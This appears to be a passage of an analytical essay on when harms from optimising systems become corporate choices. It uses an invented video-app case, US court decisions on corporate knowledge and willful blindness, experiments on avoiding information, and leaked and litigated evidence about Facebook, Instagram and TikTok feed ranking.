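This list combines the taxonomies and grades of fault already described with court decisions about companies and experiments on people who avoid information. It is not an established standard, and no court or regulator has adopted it. The questions roughly follow the order of events, and an early answer can make later ones unnecessary. For example, if nobody could have known of a harm, there is no point in asking who refused to fix it.

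An invented case illustrates the questions. A video app earns $10 billion a year from advertising. Its ranking model learns to increase the time people spend watching. It shows teenagers videos that promote extreme dieting, because those who start watching them tend to keep watching. Each showing of such a video to a user under 18 counts as one harmful exposure.

| Date | Event | The harm from then on |
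|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company launches the model after a two-week test in which watching time rose and complaints did not | Accident, and a blameless one if the test was reasonable |
| 1 May | Parents' complaints about dieting videos have doubled; the support team records this but doesn't tell the ranking team | Accident through negligence, if a careful company would have looked into it |
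| 10 September | An analyst traces the complaints to the model, estimates 200 million harmful exposures a year and tells the head of ranking | Known harm, while engineers look for a fix |
| 10 November | Engineers finish testing a fix that would prevent 60 million exposures a year and cost 0.4% of revenue, or $40 million | Known harm with a known price |
| 10 December | A launch review, the meeting that approves changes to the app, rejects the fix | Tolerated harm |
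| 10 March | A newspaper publishes the analyst's report | Depends on the company's response |

As with the anger feed, the harm becomes a choice even though the model hasn't changed. But the refusal in December doesn't make the previous spring's exposures a choice.

### What was the system set to optimise?

The video app's model did what its engineers trained it to do. If a bug had instead made it read the age 14 as 41, the engineers would probably have repaired the bug as soon as they found it, because nobody meant the model to work that way. But when a model works as designed, a fix will often lower the number that the engineers are supposed to raise, and somebody has to agree to that. Bugs can raise revenue too, and a company that finds a profitable bug and keeps it is also tolerating a harm.

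The training code is better evidence of the objective than the company's public statements, but it can also mislead. If the company launches only changes that increase watch time, it is selecting for watch time even if no model has that as its objective. An investigator therefore needs the company's criteria for launching changes as well as the code.

Experiment logs record how users who were randomly given a new version compared with the rest. They usually cover a short period and report averages. If a change makes 1% of users 30% more distressed and doesn't affect the rest, average distress rises by 0.3%, which may be too little to notice. The engineers who saw no rise in complaints in January may not have been careless, but their test is weak evidence that the model was harmless.

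People inside a company can get this question wrong, and the mistake affects the decisions that follow. General Motors (GM) sold cars with a faulty ignition switch for years before recalling them. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who investigated the delay, found that engineers had not understood that the airbags would not inflate in a crash if the engine had stalled. GM misclassified the problem, and cost then influenced its search for a fix. Valukas thought cost would not have mattered if GM had classified the problem correctly.

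### Who knew, and when?

Dated reports, meeting minutes and records of who opened a file can help show who knew about the harm, but none of them is conclusive. A manager may receive a report and never read the page that matters, or may know that teenagers watch dieting videos without knowing that the videos harm them. A lack of documents can mislead too. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes a company whose staff were nervous about putting safety concerns on paper. People at such a company may know much more than they write down.

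Whether a company knew about a harm is harder to answer when knowledge is scattered among its employees. On 1 May, the video app's support team knew that complaints had doubled, and the ranking team knew which videos the model favoured. A research team had read studies linking such videos to eating disorders. Nobody knew all three things. American courts disagree about whether a company knows what its employees would know if they talked to each other.

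The collective-knowledge doctrine treats a company as knowing the sum of what all its employees know in the course of their work. A leading example is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 by handing a single teller several cheques, each for less than that, and the bank filed no reports at the time. The trial judge applied the doctrine, telling the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted the customer and two head tellers. The appeals court upheld the conviction and called the instruction necessary because large companies divide their knowledge into compartments.

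The bank had complained that the instruction would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communication, but the jury had to find wilfulness as well as knowledge, which required that an employee had acted wilfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". There was also evidence that particular people knew. A former teller testified that a head teller had once deliberately not filed a report because the man was "a good customer". The case is therefore a poor guide to what a court should do when every employee is innocent.

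The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010) deals with that possibility. SAIC advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reusing radioactive materials and promised that it had no conflicts of interest, while also working for businesses with a stake in the subject. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly claim public money on false grounds. The trial judge told the jury to pool the knowledge of all SAIC's employees. The appeals court held that this was wrong because it would have let the jury find that SAIC knowingly made false claims even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflicts, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court objected to building guilt out of "scraps of innocent knowledge". It added that the Act already covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so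 officers can't escape liability by shielding themselves from bad news.

The two decisions concern different statutes, and neither settles how to classify harms from AI systems. The D.C. Circuit's view is more useful for separating accidents from choices, because choosing requires somebody to compare the options. From May to September, nobody at the video app could compare them. The company may well have been negligent, since a careful company would have sent the complaints to the people who could explain them.

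The answer changes if the company deliberately kept the pieces of knowledge apart. Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher at the University of Surrey, proposes pooling employees' knowledge when companies interfere with the normal flow of information. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* would allow this when a company's systems for regulating itself have become too weak to do what the law requires. An investigator should therefore find out why the complaints never reached the ranking team. The failure suggests negligence if the two teams never had reason to talk, but something worse than negligence if a manager closed the channel between them after an earlier embarrassment.

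Diamantis argues in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that courts and reformers have missed the difference between information and knowledge. Prosecutors can exploit the resulting uncertainty to bring charges that require knowledge when a company was merely negligent with its information. The company behind the video app had the information in May, but in the ordinary sense of "know", it didn't know about the harm until the analyst worked it out from that information.

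### Not wanting to know

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the best-known American test for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply deep fryers for the American market. It bought an SEB fryer in a foreign market, where it was sold without American patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could lawfully sell its own fryer, but didn't tell him about the copying. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent and wrote a favourable opinion.

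For willful blindness, the Court required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both requirements. Deliberate indifference to a known risk was not enough, because the Court wanted a test stricter than recklessness or negligence.

Suppose the video app's head of ranking hears about the complaints in May, thinks the model is probably responsible and cancels a planned study so that nobody will write down the answer. She is willfully blind under this test. If she thinks there is a real but modest chance the model is responsible and carries on as before, she is at most reckless. If it never occurs to her to order a study, she may be negligent. The missing study could be evidence of any of these three states of mind, so an investigator needs to know what she believed and why there was no study.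 A favourable outside audit is worth little if the auditors, like Pentalpha's lawyer, never received the facts that mattered.

Many people avoid information without going that far. Dana, Weber and Kuang tested this in a 2007 experiment on what they called "moral wiggle room", a situation that gives people an excuse to be selfish. Each participant chose between option A, which paid the participant $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When participants could see all the payments, 74% chose B.

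In another version, participants could see their own payments but not the stranger's. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% chose without looking. When the payments were unchanged, 37% chose B, half as many as before. Everyone who hadn't looked chose A, while three-quarters of those who had looked chose B.

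One possible explanation was that clicking the button took effort and delayed the payment. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed that difference by making participants open one of two folders, each labeled to show whether it revealed the stranger's payments. The researchers also couldn't see what any individual had chosen. The share choosing B fell from 78% with open payments to 22% with hidden ones, and 53% chose not to look. The experiment was small, with 54 students, only half of whom made the decisions, but the pattern has held up in larger samples. Across 14 studies, Grossman and Hua count 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) who stayed ignorant, though the rate in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%.

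Most of these participants would not meet the Supreme Court's test. They thought there was a 50% chance of harming the stranger, hardly a high probability, and in the original design they could stay ignorant just by not pressing a button. Yet the results suggest that many of them would have behaved better if they had known how their choice would affect the stranger. A company can benefit from this kind of ignorance even if no one cancels a study.

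Grossman and Hua also report that ignorance fell sharply when the default changed from hiding the information to making people choose, and fell again when the default was to show it. This suggests that investigators should look at what managers see without asking. If the standard report to a launch review lists watch time and revenue but gives effects on teenagers only on request, the company has made ignorance the default. An investigator should ask when the company chose that format, and whether someone removed a measure of harm after it started to look bad. But Grossman and Hua warn that some ignorance comes from inattention or limited memory. The participants were also deciding alone about a few dollars, so the percentages can't be applied directly to executives.

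### When nobody can read the optimiser

The problem is worse if nobody understands how a system gets its results. In Critch and Russell's "Harmful A/B Testing" story, X-corp survived its audit because nobody understood its testing system. Opponents of the audit argued that no existing technology could make the system understandable to a human.

In a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Diamantis explains that American law normally finds a company's state of mind in the minds of its employees. An algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state that the law recognises, so the usual search for a guilty mind fails when the algorithm did the "thinking". X-corp's system may contain patterns that amount to a method for making users depend on the company, but if no person has read those patterns, nobody knows what they contain.

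*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) tries to fill this gap with formal measures of what a company that uses AI knows, which courts could match to categories such as actual knowledge, willful blindness and recklessness. Such measures might show that a company had the means to discover a harm, but a court would still have to decide whether to treat that as equivalent to discovering it. The First and D.C. Circuits already disagree on this question for companies whose knowledge is spread among employees, and the same dispute arises when a model replaces some of those employees.

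However, the system's opacity excuses X-corp less than it appears to. X-corp was already running A/B tests that compared groups of users on different versions of the product, so it could have asked people in each group how they were doing and compared the answers. This would have shown whether a version was hurting people, though not how, and it required no understanding of the system's inner workings. Critch and Russell suggest that companies with many users could be expected to keep accounts of how they affect users' well-being.

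When an optimiser is opaque, an investigator should ask what the company decided to measure. Employees had told X-corp's managers that its checks were inadequate, so the managers knew they couldn't be sure whether the system was causing harm. That makes them look reckless, but possibly no worse, because nothing in the story shows that they thought harm was highly probable. If one of them had deleted a question about well-being from a user survey for fear of the answers, the case for willful blindness would be much stronger. The audit does little to help the company either way, because the auditors couldn't have detected the harm if it was there.

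### Was there a fix, and what would it have cost?

Once a company has tested a fix, it is possible to calculate an implied price, which is the profit that the company keeps by rejecting the fix, divided by the units of harm that the fix would have prevented. For the video app:

$40 million ÷ 60 million exposures ≈ $0.67 per exposure

This assumes that the lost revenue would have been almost entirely profit, which is plausible for an app that costs about as much to run with slightly fewer advertisements. By rejecting the fix, the reviewers showed that preventing an exposure was worth less than $0.67 to them, if they believed the figures. It might have been worth 50 cents or nothing. Other decisions can narrow the range. Suppose that the company had three options:

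| Option | Exposures prevented a year | Annual cost | Price per exposure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on searches for dieting videos | 10 million | $1 million | $0.10 | Adopted |
| Tested fix | 60 million | $40 million | $0.67 | Rejected |
| Return to the old model | 150 million | $500 million | $3.33 | Not discussed |

The company was apparently willing to pay 10 cents to prevent an exposure but not 67. It could also have gone back to the old model as early as September, before the engineers finished their work. But the old model is a much less attractive option than its average cost per prevented exposure suggests. If it would prevent the same 60 million exposures as the fix and 90 million more, those extra 90 million would cost another $460 million, or $5.11 each. Failing to go back to the old model is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than rejecting the fix.

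The price also depends on the unit. If one exposure in a thousand leads a teenager to start dieting dangerously, the fix would prevent 60,000 such cases a year for about $667 each. Readers may see the same decision differently depending on whether they learn that the company refused to spend 67 cents per exposure or $667 per case. The fraction of revenue, 0.4%, is less informative than either figure, because it shows that the company could afford the fix but not whether the fix was worth the money.

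Budgets and experiment logs provide the inputs, and both can be wrong. If the test only narrows the revenue loss to between 0.1% and 0.7%, the price could be anywhere from $0.17 to $1.17. A short test may also overstate the loss, because parents who trust the app might let their children keep it longer, or understate it, because bored users take time to leave. The fix may also have drawbacks that the calculation omits. For example, if it also hides videos by people recovering from eating disorders, the reviewers could have rejected it for the users' sake.

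Judging whether a refusal was wrong requires a value for the harm as well as the price of the fix. In negligence cases, courts can compare the two with the Hand formula. By refusing, the company chose the 60 million exposures that the fix would have prevented, not all 200 million. Its responsibility for the rest depends on what else it could have done and how hard it looked for a better fix. If 300 engineers work on increasing watch time and one works on protecting teenagers, the lack of a better fix is partly a result of the company's budget.

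### Who decided, and why?

The minutes of a launch review should record who attended, what they saw and why they rejected the fix. Suppose the minutes for 10 December give the reason as "effect on users not established". This could be sincere, and a good way to check is to see whether the reviewers apply the same standard to changes that would make money. If they had approved a new autoplay feature in November after a test of the same size, weak evidence was probably not their real reason for rejecting the fix.

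Often there is no clear decision to examine. The Vindicator reports that GM engineers presented solutions for the ignition switch to two committees in November 2004, and nothing came of it. Witnesses described a "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan, then left and did nothing. Valukas wrote that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not identify any actual decision-maker, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. His report found no evidence that any employee explicitly traded off safety against cost, according to the blog Boosting Learning (2014).

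A company can keep a harm going without anyone deciding that it is worth the money, as when committee members each expect someone else to act. GM's engineers also misunderstood how the ignition switch affected the airbags, so these findings suggest negligence more than choice, at least on the engineers' part.

Delay is harder to excuse when everyone understands the harm. If the video app's reviewers had postponed the decision each month instead of rejecting the fix, each postponement would have allowed another 5 million preventable exposures. Postponing once to repeat a test is reasonable, but reviewers who postpone several times, with no date for a decision and no new work under way, have in effect refused. X-corp did this by never finding a convenient time to change its strategy.

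### What happened after notice?

Notice is the point at which someone with the power to act has clearly learned of the harm. What a company does next can be evidence of its earlier state of mind. The Bank of New England learned on 7 August 1984 that law enforcement agencies were investigating its customer, and officers told the branch that his withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had time to report his withdrawal of 31 July, but it filed no reports on him until May 1985, shortly after a grand jury demanded its records. The First Circuit allowed the jury to consider this delay when deciding whether the earlier failures were wilful, partly because the bank had claimed they were accidents or mistakes. Pentalpha also continued after notice, selling its fryers to others after it heard that SEB had sued its first American customer.

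The head of ranking at the video app had notice on 10 September, but the period after 10 December is more revealing because the company had a fix by then. Its refusal to adopt the fix led to nearly 15 million exposures in the 90 days before the newspaper story. If the company adopts the fix two weeks after the story appears, that confirms the fix was practicable, but it doesn't show that the reviewers had thought it was right all along. Publicity may have given the company a new reason to adopt it. If the company instead takes away the analyst's access to the data, investigators have reason to suspect willful blindness from then on.

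Release dates, budgets and staffing records are better evidence of how a company responded than its public statements, because lawyers usually help write what a company publishes after a scandal. But different people may be in charge by then. How quickly a new head of ranking acts neither excuses her predecessor nor proves that he was indifferent.

### Hindsight and selective leaks

An investigator usually starts with a known harm and works backwards. This invites hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Suppose staff at the video app write 400 memos a year warning that some feature may hurt users, and ten prove correct. In March, before complaints begin to rise, the head of ranking receives a memo about dieting videos, and it looks much like the others. At the usual rate, it has a one in 40 chance of being right. A year later, the memo is the first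 thing an investigator finds, and it seems to prove that she knew the videos would hurt users.

She knew of a risk, which is different from knowing of the harm. A one-in-40 chance of harm on this scale might still justify a quick check, so failing to check could be negligent or even reckless, but it isn't a choice to accept the harm. To guard against hindsight bias, an investigator can ask for the warnings that proved wrong as well as the one that proved right. The investigator can also show the memo to people who don't know what happened and ask how worried they would have been.

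Leaked documents create a related problem because someone selected them, often for how bad they look. The newspaper might have the analyst's report and the minutes of 10 December but not a January email in which the same reviewers approved a different fix for release in April. That fix would cost $20 million a year and prevent 90 million exposures. The published documents would make it look as if the company refused to protect teenagers, while the full record suggests that it turned down one fix and found a better one within weeks, at about 22 cents per exposure prevented. Companies can select documents too, and might release the January email while withholding the September report.

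A good leak can still settle part of a case. A dated report with a named recipient who replied to it is strong evidence that at least one person knew. It is much weaker evidence that nobody acted, because that depends on documents the reader may not have. A fuller answer can take a lot of work. For the GM inquiry, Valukas's team conducted more than 350 interviews and reviewed more than 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. He told senators at the U.S. Senate's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014) that his firm had "unfettered access" to GM's witnesses and documents. GM commissioned the inquiry, which is a reason for some caution, but an outsider with thirty leaked pages should be much less certain than Valukas was.

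Wrongly finding that a harm was a choice also affects what companies are willing to study. As *Functional Corporate Knowledge* points out, companies have mixed incentives to learn about themselves, because knowledge helps them prevent misconduct but also makes them easier to prosecute. If investigators treat every internal study of a harm as a confession, companies will commission fewer studies. The video app's analyst produced the most damaging document in the case, and without her the harm would still look like an accident. A rival that never employed such an analyst would not deserve a better verdict just because it had fewer damaging documents on file.

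## Recommender feeds that gain from harmful content

Facebook and TikTok both studied the harm done by their own feeds, and this is unusually well documented. Employees leaked some of the documents, and others came out in lawsuits. Journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers chose what to quote, so the problem of selective leaks applies here too.

### How engagement ranking works

When someone opens a feed, the company's software has to pick a few posts from a very large number. An engagement-ranking system does this by predicting what the user will do with each post. School districts suing TikTok, Snap, Google and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) describe Meta's version in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). A model takes in signals about past behaviour and estimates how likely the user is to take various actions, such as resharing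 a post or watching nearly all of a video. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results and shows the post with the highest total:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

The model estimates the probabilities, but people at the company choose the weights. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on leaked documents, reports that in 2018 Facebook adopted a points system in which a like was worth 1, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. The points also depended on whether the people interacting were friends or strangers. The table leaves out this adjustment and uses invented probabilities for one user and two posts.

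| Action | Weight | Holiday photo | Angry political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 4% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 6% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.5% | 3% |
| **Score** | | **0.45** | **1.24** |

The angry post scores nearly three times as high, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. If every weight were 1, the photo would score higher, at 0.225 to 0.13. The formula can favor anger without anyone writing that preference into it, because people comment more on posts that annoy them and comments have a high weight. A furious comment also adds as many points to a post's score as a grateful one.

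The system scores each post separately, without accounting for the sequence. Forty dieting videos in a row might harm a teenager even if one would not. The school districts report that Meta's expert witness called this accumulation a "serious problem" and agreed that removing individual rule-breaking posts can't solve it.

Demoting bad posts can fail too. In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) report that a Facebook data scientist discovered in 2019 that post scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. Facebook could penalize a suspect post by halving its score, but a post with a billion points would still have 500 million and stay at the top of the feed.

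### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. According to internal documents, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The new target was a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

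Both reasons may have been sincere. In an internal training video, an employee argued that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. In tests that August, time on the platform had fallen as predicted, the decline in comments had slowed, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. The system was therefore doing what Facebook had set it to do. But Facebook used MSI both as a proxy for users' welfare and as a business target, and the two goals soon diverged.

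Facebook had some warning. Before the change, an employee wrote that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In summer 2018 many users said in Facebook's surveys that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained by email that divisive posts were spreading best and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had his own reasons to object, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year.

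Facebook's researchers reached similar conclusions. In April 2019 they reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from making about half its posts negative to 80%, and attributed this to the algorithm. Data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In December an employee argued that a company optimising for engagement had an obligation to consider the effects on society ("We are Responsible for Viral Content", quoted in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Facebook staffers fault own products*).

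Most of this evidence came from publishers and parties explaining their own behaviour. Outside data are also hard to interpret. Nieman Lab reported figures from NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, showing more divisive topics and many angry reactions about 14 months after the change. It cautioned that such content might have risen without the change.

Facebook's tests of a fix were better evidence. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", gave a post extra points for the interactions it was likely to produce as people reshared it. Suppose the angry post in the table has a 2% chance of being reshared, and each reshare would lead to two more significant comments. That adds 0.02 × 2 × 30, or 1.2 points, and almost doubles the post's score. In the tests, less false content spread when Facebook reduced this effect for civic and health information, and it made the change for those subjects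 in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Under Zuckerberg's rule, a fix that materially reduced MSI would be rejected however much harm it prevented. A manager who weighed MSI against harm would accept a larger loss of MSI if the fix prevented more harm. Hagey and Horwitz don't report what reduction he counted as material, how much the fix would have reduced MSI or how much harm it would have prevented, so the trade-off his decision implied between MSI and harm is unknown.

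Zuckerberg might have been protecting MSI because he thought it measured something good for users. That would have been reasonable in January 2018, but by 2020 his researchers had been reporting for at least a year that it rewarded outrage. He cared about some harms, since Facebook had adopted the fix for health and civic posts and was making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. But those decisions also show that the fix was workable.

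Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president, replied that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that the company had a team to find and reduce the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and noted that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. But Facebook's researchers had made the narrower claim that the change rewarded divisive posts. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight in ranking political content. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

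### The weight of an angry face

In 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Washington Post for focusing on anger, because all five new reactions, including "love" and "haha", had the same weight. The criticism is fair, and the equal weighting makes it unlikely that the engineers set out to promote anger.

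In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four likes. The next year, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on toxic posts and misinformation. Employees proposed lower weights for some reactions, but Facebook dropped, at the last minute, a plan to introduce them worldwide, and a later attempt that year also failed. In 2020 the company cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it cut anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

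The small loss is less surprising given how rarely people used the angry face. They clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at five points each, the angry clicks would add up to about 2.1 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes and 55 billion from "love". Removing the angry points would barely affect most posts, but could greatly affect the few that attracted a lot of anger.

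A company may therefore refuse a fix because it wrongly believes that the fix is expensive. The refusal still shows what cost its managers thought too high, but we should also ask why they hadn't tested the fix. Facebook routinely tested small changes to its feed, and a few weeks of data might have shown what the fix would cost.

However, the quoted documents don't show that Facebook refused in 2019 because it feared losing engagement. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" because Facebook chose not to distinguish between emotions. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on posts that make people angry. These are real objections to a company deciding which feelings count. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokesperson, said the company was still working out which content gave people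 bad experiences, including posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, so that it could reduce that content's distribution.

### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

In another case, Facebook's staff did measure a downside. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article, describes experiments whose results employees posted internally in November 2020. The company had asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and users were more likely to call widely seen posts bad. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts.

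The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary said, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable content in the feed but reduced neither sessions nor time spent, and Facebook approved it.

Probably no executive had to refuse the stronger version. According to the summary, the fall in sessions "motivated us to try a different approach", which suggests that the team abandoned its first design because it knew what would get approved. Designs that engineers dropped before seeking approval are therefore evidence, along with the company's launch criteria.

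Roose and colleagues don't report how far sessions fell, so we can't calculate what Facebook kept by choosing the weaker version. Not every lost session is a gain for users, since some may have stayed away because the demoted posts included things they wanted to read. Still, Facebook had asked users what they thought of these posts, then held back from acting fully on their answers because users opened the app less often when it did.

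Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that no change to the feed is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the employees who spoke to the newspaper had no authority over such decisions. The word "solely" means that time spent could still have been one of the reasons.

### What court filings add about Instagram

The school districts' lawsuit produced a rare figure for the cost of a fix. In 2019 Instagram announced a test of hiding the number of likes on posts, which Meta called Project Daisy. According to the school districts' brief, Meta's researchers found that this made users significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves, but tests in early 2020 also showed a 1% fall in advertising revenue and a 0.29% fall in time spent. Meta shelved the feature and brought it back in 2021 as a setting that users had to find and turn on, which only 0.72% did.

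Facebook's total revenue in 2020 was $86 billion, so 1% would be $860 million a year. The cost would be much smaller if the percentage referred only to Instagram. Meta had evidence of a benefit and an estimate of the cost, and left the old design as the default. Zuckerberg had written that he was "unconvinced" a full launch would be positive, so revenue may not have been the only reason. Some staff thought the company had set an impossible standard of proof for changes that improved well-being.

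In other cases Meta avoided measuring the effects of a safety feature. "Take a Break" was a reminder to stop after 20 minutes. The team behind it wanted to test turning it on by default for new teenage users, but couldn't, because managers thought a safety feature would be embarrassing to withdraw once launched. Under the planning documents, staff were to disregard versions that materially reduced the company's main metrics. Meta therefore launched the reminder as an option, and 0.45% of users adopted it. Meta announced that more than 90% of the teenagers who set reminders kept them on. If both figures applied to the same group, about four users in a thousand would have kept the reminder on.

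The districts also cite a technical document that allowed engineers to launch ranking changes even if they worsened safety measures by up to 0.24% for teenagers, but only 0.1% for users in general. Meta's expert agreed it was "intuitively plausible" that this protected teenagers less than it should. An innocent explanation could be that measurements are noisier for a smaller group. But both limits gave engineers written permission for some increase in harm, and small increases can add up over many launches.

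The filings' best-known allegation concerns Project Mercury, a study that Meta designed in late 2019 with the survey company Nielsen. It would compare people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram with people who carried on, without examining particular posts or features. In a pilot, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta ended the project, saying that negative media coverage of the company had influenced the answers. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked whether the coverage could account for the whole effect. Another employee worried that Meta would look like a tobacco company that kept its findings to itself, as Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) also reported.

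Stone replied that the study's method was flawed. In a fuller statement quoted by Legal Reader, he said the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome expectation effects, and that the design couldn't. This is a real problem, because people know whether they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say they do. Whether the cancellation was reasonable depends on whether Meta looked for a better design. If managers stopped the research because they expected a better study to find the same thing, the cancellation would look much more like willful blindness. Even a perfect version of the study would have measured the effect of Facebook as a whole, rather than the effect of its ranking system.

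Stone said more generally that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", and that the full record would show a decade of listening to parents and making changes to protect teenagers. More exhibits have become public since. Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, lists a 2016 email saying Zuckerberg had decided that teenagers were the top priority for early 2017. The email shows that the company had a motive to get teenagers to use its apps, but not that it knew of any harm to them.

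In *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused Meta's request to dismiss claims by 29 states without a trial. She cited Zuckerberg's testimony that Meta knew "problematic use" was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, and a document suggesting that time-limit tools served as "proof points" but weren't effective. At this stage a judge must read the evidence in favour of the side resisting dismissal, so she found only that a jury could conclude Meta knew of the harm. The same court had also let a Kentucky school district's claims against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap go ahead, in its *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*.

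### TikTok's time limit

TikTok's internal findings became public by mistake after Kentucky sued the company in October 2024. The state redacted its complaint so poorly that reporters could copy the hidden text. A judge then sealed the complaint, but Allyn, Goodman and Kerr had already read the hidden text for NPR, the American public broadcaster (*States probed TikTok for years*, 2024).

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, who could keep using the app by entering a passcode. Its own experiment had found that the limit cut their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%. According to Kentucky, TikTok didn't try to make the tool more effective. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and the company's first measure of success was whether media coverage improved public trust.

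The Associated Press's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* adds that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the tool cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. A 10% cut would have been almost 11 minutes a day, about seven times what the tool achieved. If 10% was the real limit, TikTok could have made the tool much stronger without reaching it. But an executive had reportedly approved the tool only if it had minimal effect on the company's core metrics, so the limit may have been lower.

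The school districts allege that TikTok also rejected a limit that users couldn't bypass. Douyin, the parent company's Chinese version of the app, had one by 2021. It gave verified users under 14 only 40 minutes a day and no access from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Douyin's limit shows that a strict one was technically possible, though a company may behave differently under a different government.

A time limit doesn't change how the feed ranks videos, and TikTok's staff had found problems with the ranking too. One employee followed several accounts that posted sad content and reported that the feed became mostly negative after 20 minutes. The school districts quote a proposal to add "some diversity" to feeds, "but not too much, otherwise users will leave". They say that TikTok capped how much viewing time it would accept losing to this fix, but the figure is blacked out in the public version of their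 brief. According to a document they cite, TikTok offered a feed without personalisation only in Europe because advertising revenue would fall if it offered one in the United States.

Alex Haurek, a TikTok spokesman, said that Kentucky's complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes old documents out of context. He pointed to safeguards that TikTok had introduced voluntarily, including the time limit. The limit cut measured use by an average of only a minute and a half, so it is a weak example unless it helped some heavy users much more.

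### Does the ranking cause the harm?

A company can choose to keep a harm only if its feed causes that harm. Facebook's tests are good evidence that ranking changes what people see, but it is harder to show how this affects them. Independent researchers have studied these effects in several ways.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's choices contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. This supports what Facebook's staff had said about their own feed, that engagement was a poor proxy for what users wanted. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility, but might also have shown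 people more of what they already agreed with.

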